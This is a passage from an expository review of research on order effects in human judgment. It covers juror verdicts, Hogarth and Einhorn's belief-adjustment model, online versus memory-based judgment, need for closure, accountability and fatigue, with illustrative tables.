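The conviction rate almost doubled from the first row to the last. In the first experiment, which compared only the top two orders, the estimated probability of guilt differed by a similar amount, but the difference in verdicts was not significant. In both experiments, Engel and colleagues also asked some participants halfway through which verdict they were leaning toward, and this did not significantly change the order effect.

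Engel and colleagues used a version of the case in which the evidence supports a probability of guilt above 99.9%. All the groups therefore greatly underestimated the probability of guilt, and those who read the exculpatory evidence last underestimated it the most. The researchers nevertheless recommend giving the defendant the last word, because legal systems treat a false conviction as much worse than a false acquittal.

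It is unclear why answering at the end gave recency in these experiments but not in Qiao and Lagnado's. One possible reason is that Qiao and Lagnado's participants saw four pieces of evidence together, while Engel and colleagues' participants saw each piece once and had to remember it. If so, order effects depend considerably on whether people can look back at the evidence, a factor the prediction table leaves out. A meta-analysis, *Predicting Serial Position Effects*, also lists reliance on recall among the conditions that probably affect order effects, along with accountability and the volume and type of information. It concludes that its results undermine key assumptions of the belief-adjustment model.

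Qiao and Lagnado suggest a different explanation, based on Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie's "story model". According to this model, jurors fit the evidence into a story, and the causes and events in the story matter more than the order in which the two sides spoke. People who answer only at the end might build such a story, while people who answer after each piece of evidence have less opportunity to.

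But Engel and colleagues found signs of a similar process alongside strong recency. Their participants rated how convincing clues were, first in unrelated everyday situations and then after giving a verdict. The second ratings had shifted toward the verdict by about 4 to 5% of the scale, so people were adjusting their view of the evidence to fit their conclusion. The shift did not differ detectably between presentation orders. Making the evidence cohere evidently does not protect people from order effects. Engel and colleagues also note that this process could lead to either primacy or recency, depending on whether people interpret later evidence to fit the early evidence or pay most attention to the latest evidence.

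*The effect of evidence order on jurors' verdicts* (2021) also reports recency. Participants read about a homicide trial with four pieces of evidence, two strong and two weak, and gave a verdict. They convicted more often when the last piece was strong. In the first experiments, the strong evidence was fingerprints and a video confession. The effect held in a later experiment where DNA replaced the fingerprints as strong evidence and the fingerprints became weak, so it did not depend on one particular type of evidence. Another experiment, designed to look for primacy, used a different trial with six pieces of evidence and again found only recency. If the weak evidence still pointed slightly toward guilt, these were consistent series, and the results are another case of recency where the model predicts none in evaluation mode.

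Earlier studies of mock jurors gave more mixed results. Engel and colleagues describe an experiment by Kerstholt and Jackson (1998) that also compared response modes. Participants who judged guilt after each piece of evidence showed recency in all conditions, while those who judged only at the end showed it only if they had received background information. This would fit Hogarth and Einhorn's account if the background information made the task demanding enough that people processed the evidence item by item.

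Two other studies in the same review are harder to reconcile with the model. Pennington (1982) found more guilty verdicts when the strongest witness statements came first. Stone (1969) found clear primacy even though participants marked a tentative verdict after reading each side's case, which should have encouraged recency.

With complex evidence, step-by-step responding has mostly produced the predicted recency, although Stone's study is an exception. End-of-sequence responding has often produced recency in newer experiments, but not reliably.

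Recency in a final judgment does not confirm that people switched to item-by-item processing, because a highly sensitive judge can also show recency after a single adjustment. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need evidence of what people believe partway through the series, but asking for it changes the response mode.

### Long series

The prediction about long series has had few direct tests, and the best-known ones went against it. Pinsker (2011) studied how people revise their estimate of a stock's price after a long run of good news and a long run of bad news. Two of his experiments used undergraduates, and a third used nonprofessional investors. Some participants received the news items one at a time, and others received them together.

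Pinsker found recency in every condition of all three experiments. In the experiments with 40 disclosures, it was significantly stronger when the disclosures came one at a time. El-Gazzar and colleagues, who review this work, say that the evidence of recency was weak with ten good and ten bad disclosures but strong with twenty of each.

A comparison between separate experiments is not ideal, and weak evidence of an effect is not quite the same as a small effect. Still, if the effect did grow with length, the growth is informative. Suppose that each disclosure initially moves the belief 5% of the way toward one end of the scale. The formulas of the belief-adjustment model then give the following order effects:

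| Sensitivity | 10 good and 10 bad | 20 good and 20 bad |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stays constant | Recency of 0.16 | Recency of 0.41 |
| Falls by 10% per item | Primacy of 0.14 | Primacy of 0.29 |

If people's sensitivity to evidence stays constant, the model predicts that recency increases with series length, because a longer run of bad news wipes out more of the effect of the good news before it. Pinsker's results are therefore compatible with the basic adjustment process, but they show no sign of the declining sensitivity that is supposed to make long series different.

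Pietsch and Messier don't find Pinsker's results entirely surprising. They argue that his disclosures were too simple to tire participants much, and that the total amount of information was probably too small for new items to seem unimportant. Pinsker offers a similar explanation. He found evidence that nonprofessional investors can actively seek information, which would keep their attention from declining.

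The point about fatigue is reasonable, but the other point is a bigger problem for the model. The fortieth disclosure is a small share of what came before, however simple the disclosures are, and Hogarth and Einhorn expected this to reduce people's sensitivity. If 40 simple items are not enough to make a series long, then the number of items is a poor measure of length, and a cut-off of 17 has little meaning.

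In a later experiment, participants traded in a laboratory market while receiving a long series of disclosures. According to El-Gazzar and colleagues, Daigle, Pinsker and Pitre (2015), in *The impact of order effects on nonprofessional investors' belief revision*, found initial primacy that turned into recency over time. Under the model, one would instead expect recency early on and primacy once sensitivity has had time to fall.

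Some long series do produce primacy. In *The primacy order effect in complex decision making*, Rey, Le Goff and colleagues showed people 48 sentences describing four cars, 12 attributes per car, and then asked which car they would buy. Two of the cars had the same good and bad attributes in a different order. People strongly preferred the one whose good attributes came first, and they never noticed that the attributes were the same. The preference was still strong in a second experiment, in which these two cars had no more good attributes than the others.

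This agrees with the table, but it does not show that length was responsible. The model predicts a force toward primacy if all 48 sentences count as one long series. It also predicts primacy if only the 12 sentences about each car count, because they form a short series of simple items with one response at the end.

Pietsch and Messier also cite a 1959 experiment in which Anderson, as they read it, found that recency disappears at some point in a long series and then gives way to primacy. Qiao and Lagnado cite the same work as a case of recency in successive judgments of prosecution and defense evidence. Each description could be true of a different part of the series. The experiment predates the model by more than thirty years, so it provides some support for the idea of declining sensitivity but is not a new test of the prediction.

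A better test would use the same kind of items in series of, say, 6, 20 and 40, and mix good and bad items throughout. If all the good items come in one block and all the bad items in another, a longer series also has a longer final run in one direction. With mixed items, estimating a temporal weighting curve at each length would show whether late items lose influence as the series grows.

### What counts as complex, and what counts as an item

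Some of the disagreement between studies comes from the terms in the prediction table. "Complex" combines how much information each item contains with how unfamiliar the judge is with the task, and a case can be high on one and low on the other. An experienced investigator reading a detailed forensic report has a lot of information to process but is doing a familiar job. We cannot tell from the table whether to expect primacy or recency in that investigator's final judgment.

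Pietsch and Messier describe a 1993 experiment by Kennedy in which MBA students, who were unfamiliar with the task, and auditors, who were familiar with it, judged whether a company would survive. When they answered at the end, the students showed recency and the auditors showed no order effect. Pietsch and Messier count both results as consistent with the model because they regard the task as complex for the students and simple for the auditors. But for simple items the table predicts primacy, which the auditors did not show.

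Researchers also haven't agreed on how complex a task must be before people should switch to item-by-item processing. Qiao and Lagnado classified their case as complex by Hogarth and Einhorn's definition, but when they found no recency at the end, they suggested that it may not have been complex enough. This may well be true, but anyone could say the same about any complex task that produces no recency. The prediction is testable only if researchers measure complexity separately, for instance by asking people how difficult the task is or testing how much they can remember, and decide before the experiment what level should be enough.

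The term "item" is just as unclear. Qiao and Lagnado's participants read either eight pieces of evidence or two sets, depending on how one counts. Pinsker's 40 disclosures could be 40 items or, for participants who received the good news and the bad news in separate blocks, two. If they count as two, the series was short and the model predicts recency.

The person judging may also divide the evidence differently from the experimenter. Sarnoff concludes from his data that people process signals in aggregate, and a juror who hears five witnesses discuss forensic evidence might likewise remember it as one item. The number of items determines which row of the table applies, and the boundaries between them determine when the belief changes, so researchers need to know how people group the evidence before they can say what the model predicts for a long record.

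## Judgments formed while watching and judgments built from memory

Someone who answers only at the end of a series may have been judging all along or may begin only when asked. The response mode is the same in both cases, but the processing differs. Hastie and Park (1986), in *The Relationship Between Memory and Judgment*, called the first an online judgment, in which people form an opinion and update it as information arrives, and the second a memory-based judgment, in which they construct the opinion afterwards from what they can recall.

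### The steps of each route

Suppose two people sit through a job interview, one to score the candidate and the other to operate the video link. After each answer, the scorer decides how good it was, adjusts an overall impression and can then forget the answer. At the end, the scorer only has to report the impression. The operator follows the conversation without evaluating it. If someone then asks whether the company should hire the candidate, the operator has to evaluate whatever answers come to mind and combine those evaluations.

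Beauvois and Cambon (1997) describe the online route as a chain of implicit judgments, each formed from the previous judgment and one new item. To say how much the first item mattered, an online judge would have to reconstruct the whole chain, but may no longer remember the items. It is easier to rely on a theory of how such items usually affect people, so the judge's explanation of a score may not accurately describe what produced it.

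The online route has no characteristic order effect, because the direction depends on how the person updates. In the belief-adjustment model, steady sensitivity to new evidence produces recency when the evidence is mixed, while quickly falling sensitivity produces primacy. Events after the last item should not change the order effect, because the opinion is already complete.

In the memory-based route, an item counts only if it comes to mind, so the temporal weighting curve should have the same shape as the recall curve. People usually recall the first and last items of a list best, and a distracting task after the list mainly hurts recall of the last ones. The table gives invented chances of recalling each of six items, three favorable ones followed by three unfavorable ones:

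| | Item 1 (+) | Item 2 (+) | Item 3 (+) | Item 4 (−) | Item 5 (−) | Item 6 (−) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Immediately | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| After a distracting task | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

A judge who answers immediately recalls an average of 1.3 favorable items and 1.7 unfavorable ones, so the judgment leans toward the late, unfavorable evidence. After the distracting task, the judge recalls an average of 1.3 favorable items and 1.0 unfavorable ones, so the judgment leans toward the early, favorable evidence. The short delay changes recency into primacy, even though the judge evaluates each item the same way.

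### What a correlation with recall can show

Hastie and Park's test compares what people recall with how they judge. If people judge from memory, those who recall more of the good items should judge more favorably. If they formed the judgment online, as the items arrived, recall and judgment need not be related.

Hastie and Park sorted the existing explanations into five models. The availability model is the memory-based route. The other four can all apply to online judgments:

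- Independent processing: people store the judgment and the items separately, so the two are uncorrelated.
- Biased retrieval: people already have a judgment, and it steers what they later recall. The correlation is positive, but the judgment is the cause.
- Biased encoding: an early judgment makes people store items that agree with it, which also gives a positive correlation.
- Incongruity-biased encoding: people think longer about items that contradict their judgment and remember those better, so the correlation is negative.

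Hastie and Park conclude that, in practice, online tasks usually give a correlation near zero. A positive correlation is harder to interpret than a zero correlation because two of the online models also predict it.

A zero correlation can also mislead if the memory test is poor. Moser (1992) ran two experiments in *Does Memory Affect Judgment?* that compared ordinary recall of the original information with "self-generated" measures, meant to capture what people had in mind when they judged. In a direct comparison, the self-generated measure was related to the judgment and ordinary recall was not. Aldrovandi, Poirier and colleagues (2009) likewise argue in *Memory strategies mediate the relationships between memory and judgment* that detecting a relationship requires fuller memory measures than Hastie and Park's. Some of the evidence for online judgment may therefore reflect weak tests of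 memory.

### Recall and impressions come apart

Anderson and Hubert proposed in 1963, before Hastie and Park introduced their terms, that people store an impression separately from the words behind it. In their experiments, people heard lists of trait adjectives and rated the person described, and some also had to recall the words. They recalled the late words best, but the early words tended to influence their impressions more. If people had built their impressions from the words they could recall, the late words should have had more influence. *Affect and Memory*, a dissertation on this problem, notes that several studies found the same pattern, with primacy in impressions and recency in recall.

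The experiment by Dreben and colleagues is a stronger test because it changed the order effect in the impressions. Three of its five groups rated the person after every item. Between items, one of these groups did other trait ratings, one did math problems, and one went straight on to the next item. In all three, the latest item affected each rating most. The other two groups rated the person only at the end and showed slight primacy, whether or not they then had to recall the items.

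Recall hardly changed between conditions, even though early items had more weight in the impressions in one condition and late items had more in the other. The correlations between an item's recall and its weight in the impression were low and not significant. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 16 people, so the study could have missed a modest correlation. But if the impressions had come from recall, it would be hard to explain why their order effect reversed while recall stayed nearly the same.

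### A delay between the evidence and the judgment

Correlations don't show what causes what, so some researchers have tried to change people's memory and see whether their judgments change too. Aldrovandi, Poirier and colleagues (2011), in *Now I like it, now I don't*, did this after the list had ended, to avoid disturbing any judgment people formed while reading.

The 72 participants who remained after exclusions read lists of six words and rated how pleasant each list was. They knew in advance that they would rate the lists. Most lists contained one strongly negative word among neutral ones. On half the trials, participants rated the list immediately, and on the other half they first spent ten seconds on a letter task.

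The delay reduced recall of a negative word at the end of the list, but not of one at the beginning or in the middle. Participants also rated lists that ended with the negative word about half a standard deviation less unpleasant after the delay, while their ratings of the other lists did not change reliably. A purely online judge should have given the same rating with or without the delay.

Ratings were also related to what participants recalled. Participants rated a list with a negative word about 12 points lower on the 100-point scale than lists of neutral words when they later recalled the negative word, and 6 points lower when they did not.

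People who were tested immediately recalled the first word better than the middle ones, yet a negative word lowered ratings about as much at the start of a list as in the middle. If ratings simply followed recall, they should have shown primacy too.

In *All's Eco‐Friendly That Ends Eco‐Friendly (If Remembered as Such)*, Sörqvist, Skog and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments in which participants went through short sequences of food products labeled for environmental impact, then rated the whole sequence's environmental friendliness from 1 to 9. Most labels were yellow, for a moderate impact, and at most one item or pair in a sequence had green or red labels. Green labels raised the rating more, and red labels lowered it more, when they came last than when they came first, and none of the experiments showed a primacy effect.

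In the first experiment, 32 participants got an arithmetic question after every choice, including the last. This did not change the recency effect. In the second, 60 participants sometimes had to add three numbers between the end of the sequence and the rating. When they did, the recency effect shrank or disappeared.

The third and fourth experiments also tested whether participants remembered the color of an item's label. Without a delay, they remembered a red or green label best when it came last, and their ratings showed recency. With a delay, neither their memory nor their ratings showed a significant recency effect. However, the recency effect in ratings did not differ significantly between the two experiments. The evidence that the delay impaired memory for the last label was also weak. The usual significance test found an impairment (p = 0.008), but the Bayesian test slightly favored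 no difference.

Sörqvist and colleagues favor a memory-based explanation. They think the last item is easier to retrieve because it stands out in time, but that it stands out less as the delay grows. But they call their evidence for the link between memory and judgment "merely correlational", because the delay may have affected both without one causing the other.

For example, an online judge might still have been taking in the last item when the distracting task began, since in these experiments it started within about two seconds of the end of the list. This interruption would reduce recency in the judgment even if the judge never consulted memory. The first food experiment is some evidence against this explanation, because a single arithmetic problem took about five seconds and left the recency effect intact. A better test would give people a few seconds after the last item before distracting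 them.

### Judgments after minutes and after weeks

A few seconds of arithmetic is a much smaller disturbance than spreading the evidence over weeks. Rottman and Zhang (2025), in *Learning about causal relations that change over time*, had 186 people, mostly undergraduates, use their phones to learn whether a fictitious medicine worsened a symptom such as arthritis pain. Each participant saw 24 events in one sitting, about 15 seconds apart, and another 24 at one a day.

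The medicine had no effect in one half of each series and raised the probability of pain by 67 percentage points in the other. Some participants saw the half with no effect first and others saw it last, so a difference between the two groups' overall judgments would be an order effect. Each event had its own picture, such as a flower shop or a gym. At the end, participants saw each picture again and had to say whether they had taken the medicine and felt pain on that occasion.

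| | 24 events in one sitting | One event a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overall judgments | No significant order effect in any of five measures | Recency in four of five measures |
| Memory for what happened in each event | Better for the first event than for the middle ones | No significant advantage for the first or last event |

Judgments and memory for individual events followed different patterns in both conditions. In the single sitting, people remembered the first event especially well, but their judgments did not favor early evidence. Over 24 days, their judgments favored recent events, although they remembered the last event no better than those in the middle. Rottman and Zhang conclude that memories of individual events are not the main basis of causal judgments, though a few vivid ones might still contribute.

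The recency effect over 24 days was modest, between 0.33 and 0.52 standard deviations, and the main analysis found no significant difference between the two timescales. The effect was numerically largest when participants had to give the medicine's average effect over all 24 days, so it probably didn't arise only because people took a vague question to be about the medicine's current effect.

Participants also noticed that the medicine's effect had changed, and could say in which direction. Their memories of individual events reflected much less of this change. When Rottman and Zhang calculated the medicine's effect in each half from what participants remembered, the halves differed by 17 percentage points in the short version and 4 in the long one. The true difference was 67 points.

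Each route, in its simple form, has trouble explaining this result. Participants who noticed the change don't seem to have worked it out from remembered events. But a judge who carries forward only a current belief, as in the belief-adjustment model, couldn't have noticed it either, because that belief contains no record of earlier ones. People may keep a rough impression of the early period along with their current one. Another possibility, which Rottman and Zhang also raise, is that participants remembered what the medicine had done but not which picture went with it. Their test would not have detected such memories.

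### What decides the route

Whether people judge online or from memory depends most directly on whether they know beforehand that they will have to judge. Researchers who want memory-based judgments typically ask for them without warning after participants have read the material, or give participants another purpose while they read. McConnell, Sherman and Hamilton (1994) had people read statements about individuals or groups. Those told to form an impression made online judgments, and those told to assess the statements' comprehensibility made memory-based ones. When told only to remember the statements, people made more online judgments about individuals than about groups.

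People do not always need an instruction to form a judgment. *Impression Formation*, a dissertation that extends a 1987 model by Lichtenstein and Srull, describes the person's goals when the information arrives as the deciding factor. Recall and judgment should correspond closely only if the person did not spontaneously evaluate the target at that point.

It presumably also matters which judgment people expect to give. The interviewer who has been tracking a candidate's competence has no running score for honesty. If the company asks about honesty at the end, the interviewer must either think back or guess from the general impression. (How much to tell raters in advance is a matter for the later section on labeling procedures.)

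Researchers who study causal learning have proposed that memory load leads to recency through a mechanism other than forgetting the early items. According to Rottman and Zhang's review, a learner with memory to spare forms a strong early hypothesis and keeps it, which produces primacy. When another task uses up that capacity, the learner simply updates after each event, which produces recency. Consistent with this, experiments have found more recency under load, and people with more working memory show slightly more primacy. *A train of thought in product experientiality* (Offergeld, Martinez and Ferreira, 2020) cites similar earlier work on products, in which distracted people with high working memory were better able to recall the first cue and based their judgment on it.

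Hogarth and Einhorn likewise expect people to fall back on item-by-item revision when complex items give them too much to hold in mind. But not every extra task has this effect. The math problems in Dreben and colleagues' experiment and the arithmetic between food choices made no clear difference to the order effects.

After a delay, people should rely more on whatever they still remember. This may be only an earlier impression if they have forgotten the items, or the few items they can still recall if they never formed one. In the food experiments, the delay moved ratings toward the middle of the scale, as one would expect if people had forgotten the label and were partly guessing.

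The evidence on whether delay also increases the influence of early items is mixed. Sörqvist and colleagues cite Montgomery and Unnava (2009), who found that it did, but did not find this themselves. In their second experiment, the delay if anything weakened the first item's influence. The medicine study doesn't resolve this question, because its long version lengthened both the gaps between events and the wait before the judgment.

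### Judgments that mix both routes

One objection to Hastie and Park's distinction is that most real judgments are partly online and partly memory-based. For example, a juror may form a view during the trial and then go back over the testimony before voting.

Much of the evidence supports this objection. Aldrovandi and colleagues' participants knew they would have to rate each list, so they should have formed their judgments online, but a delay still changed some of the ratings. By contrast, Mason, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *The role of episodic memory sampling in evaluation*, showed people sequences of numbers, asked them to recall as many as they could, and asked how much they would pay for another draw from the same sequence. The offers reflected more information about the sequence than the recalled numbers contained. Mason, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs between remembering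 and online evaluation in retrospective evaluation*, treat the two as activities that can compete.

The distinction is still useful if we treat it as a matter of degree. In the simplest version, the final judgment is a weighted average:

J = (1 − m)O + mM

O is the opinion formed online, M is the judgment the person would construct from recalled items alone, and m is the weight of M in the final judgment. A distracting task after the last item should change M but not O. If the task reduces the recency effect by 0.4 in M and by 0.1 in the final judgment, then m is about 0.1/0.4, or a quarter.

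This only works if researchers measure recall well enough to estimate M and fix m before looking at the order effect. Otherwise a mixed account can explain any order effect, because recency can be attributed to online updating in one study and to recall of the last items in the next. The share may also change within a single judgment. Someone with a clear impression may simply report it, while someone who is torn has more reason to think back over the evidence, which gives the most easily recalled items another chance to affect the judgment.

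## Accountability, need for closure and fatigue

People who form an opinion while evidence is still arriving may lose interest in revising it. In *The Psychology of Closed-Mindedness*, the social psychologist Arie Kruglanski (2004) uses this tendency to explain primacy. He calls the desire for a firm answer, whatever it turns out to be, the need for closure. An admissions officer who wants to know an applicant's test score, and doesn't mind what it is, has this need. The applicant's mother hopes for a high score, and Kruglanski treats this desire for a specific answer as a separate motive.

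### Seizing and freezing

A strong need for closure favors primacy in two ways. People with this need hurry to reach an answer, so they seize on the first evidence that suggests one. Once they have an answer, they want to keep it, so they freeze and give later evidence little weight.

According to Kruglanski, the need for closure rises when thinking becomes more burdensome or a quick answer becomes more useful. Deadlines, noise, dull tasks, tiredness and alcohol should raise it, while fear of making a mistake should lower it. People may not be aware of this. Those who stop early may feel that they have considered the right amount of evidence, and they are often more confident than people who considered more.

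In 1993, Kruglanski, Webster and Klem tested whether the need for closure can make people either easier or harder to persuade. Participants read about a lawsuit involving an airline and a lumber company, then discussed the verdict with a supposed fellow participant who argued for the other side. Half had also read a legal analysis that gave them grounds for a firm opinion. For some participants, a noisy printer ran throughout.

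The noise made participants with the legal analysis harder to persuade and those without it easier to persuade. The effect of a need for closure therefore depends on whether people already have an opinion to protect. *When the Need for Closure Promotes Complex Cognition* reviews other conditions in which people with this need think in more complex ways.

If a series opens with vague items, people have nothing to seize on yet, so the temporal weighting curve should peak at the first item clear enough to support an opinion, wherever it comes. An experiment that compares only the first and second halves of a series could miss this peak.

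### Time pressure and the fear of being wrong

Kruglanski and Freund (1983), in *The freezing and un-freezing of lay inferences*, reported three experiments, on primacy, ethnic stereotyping and numerical anchoring. The participants were 200 high school students and 144 female teacher trainees. The researchers varied the time pressure on participants and how much they had to fear that someone would evaluate their judgment and find it wrong. In the primacy experiment, time pressure increased the primacy effect and the prospect of evaluation reduced it.

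Kruglanski and Freund also expected time pressure to matter more to people who feared evaluation. Because these people are afraid of making a mistake, they would use extra time to keep considering the evidence, which a deadline prevents. People without that fear may freeze early even when they have plenty of time, so a deadline changes little for them.

In the anchoring experiment, participants chose which of two events was more likely. Some events required several things to happen, and others required only one of several. People tend to start from the probability of a single component and adjust too little, so they overestimate the first kind of event and underestimate the second. Time pressure increased both errors, and telling participants that they would be accountable reduced both errors. If the same holds for evidence in a series, need for closure reduces w, the weight that the belief-adjustment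 model gives to the adjustment a judge makes after using the first item as an anchor.

In *The Freezing and Unfreezing of Impressional Primacy*, Freund, Kruglanski and Shpitzajzen (1985) reported three further experiments that varied the same two motives in other ways. To raise the need for a clear answer, they used time pressure or asked for a single overall judgment instead of judgments on several dimensions. To raise the fear of being wrong, they told participants that a mistake could harm the person they were judging, or that others would evaluate their judgment. Primacy changed as predicted in all three experiments. The harm condition suggests that concern about a mistake can reduce primacy even when people are not worried about how they look to others.

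People also differ in how much they generally want closure. Webster and Kruglanski (1994), in *Individual differences in need for cognitive closure*, introduced a questionnaire covering several traits, including discomfort with ambiguity, decisiveness and preference for order. Kruglanski reports that people with higher scores show more primacy.

These studies used a variety of methods, so their results probably do not depend on something peculiar to deadlines. But Kruglanski was an author of all of them, so they are less independent than their number suggests.

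The theory predicts something different for people who want a specific answer. Suppose a parent hears mixed news about a child at a school meeting. If the good news comes first, the theory predicts that the parent will freeze on it and discount the rest. If the bad news comes first, the parent will keep listening closely, and the good news that follows may dominate. Kruglanski knew of no direct evidence for this when he wrote the book. If the prediction is right, the order-reversal design could be misleading, because parents in both groups would judge the child too favorably and the difference between the groups might be small.

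### Accountability before and after the evidence

The social psychologist Philip Tetlock studied accountability, by which he means pressure to justify one's views to others. In his 1983 experiment, people read evidence from a criminal case and judged whether the defendant was guilty. Those who did not expect to justify their judgment showed primacy, but those who learned before reading that they would have to justify it did not. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, add that accountability improved participants' recall of the evidence.

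Another group did not learn they were accountable until they had read all the evidence, and they still showed primacy. This suggests that accountability works during encoding, when people take in and interpret the evidence. If primacy arose only when people formed their final answer, a late warning should have reduced it too, because they had not yet answered and had the same reason to be careful.

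A less interesting explanation is that people who got the late warning were willing to reconsider but could not remember the case well enough. Researchers could test this by giving them the file again after the warning. If primacy then disappeared, people had only been unable to recall the evidence, but if it persisted, the first impression itself was resistant to revision.

Tetlock and Kim (1987), in *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, found the same effect of timing in a task with correct answers. Participants saw how real people had answered 16 items of a personality test and predicted their answers to 16 more. Those who knew from the start that they would have to justify their predictions were more accurate than those who learned this afterwards or were never accountable. Their confidence also matched their accuracy better. The result supports the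 view that a late warning does little, although the experiment did not test order effects.

An early opinion can also affect encoding, as Bond, Carlson and colleagues (2006) found that people who already lean one way distort later information to fit. Distorting late evidence differs from ignoring it. A distracted juror might miss the defense's alibi, whereas a juror who leans toward guilt might hear it clearly and find it unconvincing.

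Advice to keep an open mind does not prevent this distortion. Scientific American's *Tentative Verdicts Distort Jurors' Final Decisions* describes a study in which Carlson and Russo gave 126 students a mock civil case and another 122 a mock criminal case. All of them first watched a 20-minute video, made for Wisconsin jurors, that warned against hasty opinions, but their early leanings still distorted how they saw new evidence. Because everyone watched the video, the study can't show whether it reduced the distortion.

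### Fatigue

Webster, Richter and Kruglanski (1996), in *On Leaping to Conclusions When Feeling Tired*, found that students who were mentally tired from a long final exam showed more primacy in their impressions of a person than students who were not tired. The difference disappeared when the researchers made both groups accountable for their impressions.

Webster and colleagues suggest that tiredness makes thinking feel like more effort, which raises the need for closure, and that accountability lowers that need again. They also discuss the possibility that tired people have less mental capacity. The effect of accountability counts somewhat against this explanation, because having to justify an impression does not make anyone less tired. But tired people may still have enough capacity for a short task if they have a reason to use it. An exam may also make students impatient to leave, which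 would raise their need for closure even if they were not tired.

Offergeld (2016) describes work on distraction by Biswas and colleagues, in which shoppers received one strong and one weak sign of a product's quality. Undistracted shoppers rated the product higher when the strong sign came first, and distracted shoppers rated it higher when the strong sign came last. A second task has also tended to produce recency in studies of causal learning. If fatigue only reduced capacity, it should presumably also favor late evidence, but the tired students gave more weight to early evidence. The tasks differed, so the comparison is suggestive at best, though it fits the idea that tired people can take in later items but don't make the effort.

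Hogarth and Einhorn's model links primacy to fatigue that builds up over a long series, but the students in this experiment were tired before they began. If tiredness lowered their sensitivity to every item equally, and they revised step by step in evaluation mode, the model would predict weaker recency and no primacy. The model can account for the result only if tired people either lose sensitivity faster during the series or anchor on the first item and adjust less for the rest.

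### Who the judge answers to, and for what

Accountability can reduce bias, have no effect on it or make it worse. Lerner and Tetlock (2003), in *Bridging Individual, Interpersonal, and Institutional Approaches to Judgment and Decision Making*, propose a framework for predicting which will happen. The effect depends largely on whether people know what their audience thinks and whether they have already taken a position.

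Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested both factors with 325 people, who gave their views on four political issues, including capital punishment and affirmative action. Some expected to justify their views to a liberal, some to a conservative and some to a person whose views they did not know. Others were not accountable to anyone. Participants wrote down their thoughts before or after stating their positions.

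People who knew their audience's views moved their own views closer to them. Those who did not know these views, and had not yet taken a position, thought about the issues in more complex ways and tried to anticipate objections. Accountable people who had already stated a position mainly looked for reasons they were right.

If people also conform to a known audience's view when they judge a series of evidence, an order effect could disappear without their weighing the evidence any better. For example, mock jurors who have to justify their verdict to someone they know thinks the defendant is guilty might all vote guilty, whatever order they heard the evidence in. Researchers therefore need to check whether judgments moved toward the audience's view, as well as whether the order effect disappeared.

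Accountability might increase primacy when people respond step by step, because they may feel they have to defend each response. The belief-adjustment model predicts recency for step-by-step responding, so the two tendencies would work against each other. A direct test would be to have people give their first response before telling them they are accountable.

Professionals also pay attention to what their audience wants to hear. In *Do the Right Thing*, staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasize what was acceptable to the people they answered to rather than the most accurate information.

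Accountable people can give weight to irrelevant evidence even when they don't know their audience's views. Tetlock and Boettger asked 160 undergraduates to make two predictions about other people. One was the grade average of a student who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Some participants also read irrelevant facts, for example that the student played tennis a few times a month. These facts made predictions less extreme, especially among accountable participants. Accountable participants also responded more strongly to additional facts that were relevant. Accountability made people use more of the information but did not make them better at telling which of it was useful.

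Weighting early and late evidence more equally does not always improve judgment. If the first of ten items is informative and the other nine are irrelevant, a judge who freezes after the first item will do better than one who averages all ten.

What people are accountable for may also matter. Under process accountability they must explain how they reached a judgment, and under outcome accountability they answer for whether it was right. Many researchers have recommended process accountability because they expected it to encourage more careful thought. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to process accountability, outcome accountability, a mixture of the two or neither, and followed them for ten months. The accountable forecasters were more accurate than the others, and outcome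 accountability improved accuracy too.

The tournament measured accuracy, not order effects, so it can't show which kind of accountability reduces primacy more. Outcome accountability also requires a known outcome. Forecasters eventually get one, but jurors may never learn whether the defendant was guilty.

### From primacy to recency

If accountability works by making people give more weight to later evidence, it could make them give it too much. The table illustrates this by applying the belief-adjustment model to the earlier example, in which a judge anchors on the first of six items (three worth 0.8 and three worth 0.2, in separate blocks) and makes one adjustment for the other five. It shows what happens as the weight of that adjustment, w, increases, ignoring the contrast effect.

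| w | Weight of the first item | Weight of each later item | Order effect in the final belief |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.06 | Primacy of 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.10 | Primacy of 0.24 |
| 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.17 | None |
| 1 | 0 | 0.20 | Recency of 0.12 |

A tired judge in a hurry might be near the top of the table, and an accountable judge further down. Under the formula, the accountable judge could go past the row with no order effect. This would be easier with only two items, where the balance point is lower.

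The risk is similar for someone who revises after every item. If accountability keeps people attentive throughout a series, it prevents the fall in sensitivity that causes primacy but leaves the contrast effect in place.

Tetlock's accountable participants apparently did not overcorrect, since the order effect disappeared instead of reversing. But his task produced primacy, and many tasks do not. *Law and order effects* gave 407 law students a murder case with incriminating and exonerating evidence in various orders. The researchers predicted primacy but found recency in the students' ratings of guilt.

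*Do Researchers Anchor Their Beliefs on the Outcome of an Initial Study?* also predicted primacy in a preregistered experiment. Undergraduates and academics judged an effect from a small study followed by a larger one with a conflicting result. Both groups showed recency. A failed replication reduced their trust in the effect more than a failed initial study did, which looks like the contrast effect.

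More thinking does not always reduce primacy. Petty and colleagues (2001) had people read arguments for and against a new exam policy. When the arguments were grouped into distinct chunks, people who enjoy thinking showed more primacy than people who don't. They may have thought hard enough about the first chunk to form a firm opinion before they reached the second. The finding is compatible with Kruglanski's theory, since people can freeze on any firm opinion, but it makes the effect of extra motivation harder to predict.

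In tasks that already show recency, accountability should increase recency if it only makes people give more weight to each new item. If it makes them compare all the evidence before they answer, it should reduce both primacy and recency. Tetlock's result fits either possibility, because removing primacy requires more weight on late evidence in both cases. Accounting is a good field for testing which is right, because auditors routinely have to justify their conclusions, and Pietsch and Messier include both accountability and time pressure in their version of the belief-adjustment model.

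## Leaky and bounded accumulation of evidence in perception

Order effects also occur in perceptual decisions that take a second or two, so people have little time to tire or to fit the evidence into a story. These decisions are convenient to study because researchers can control the evidence at every moment and repeat the task thousands of times with the same person.

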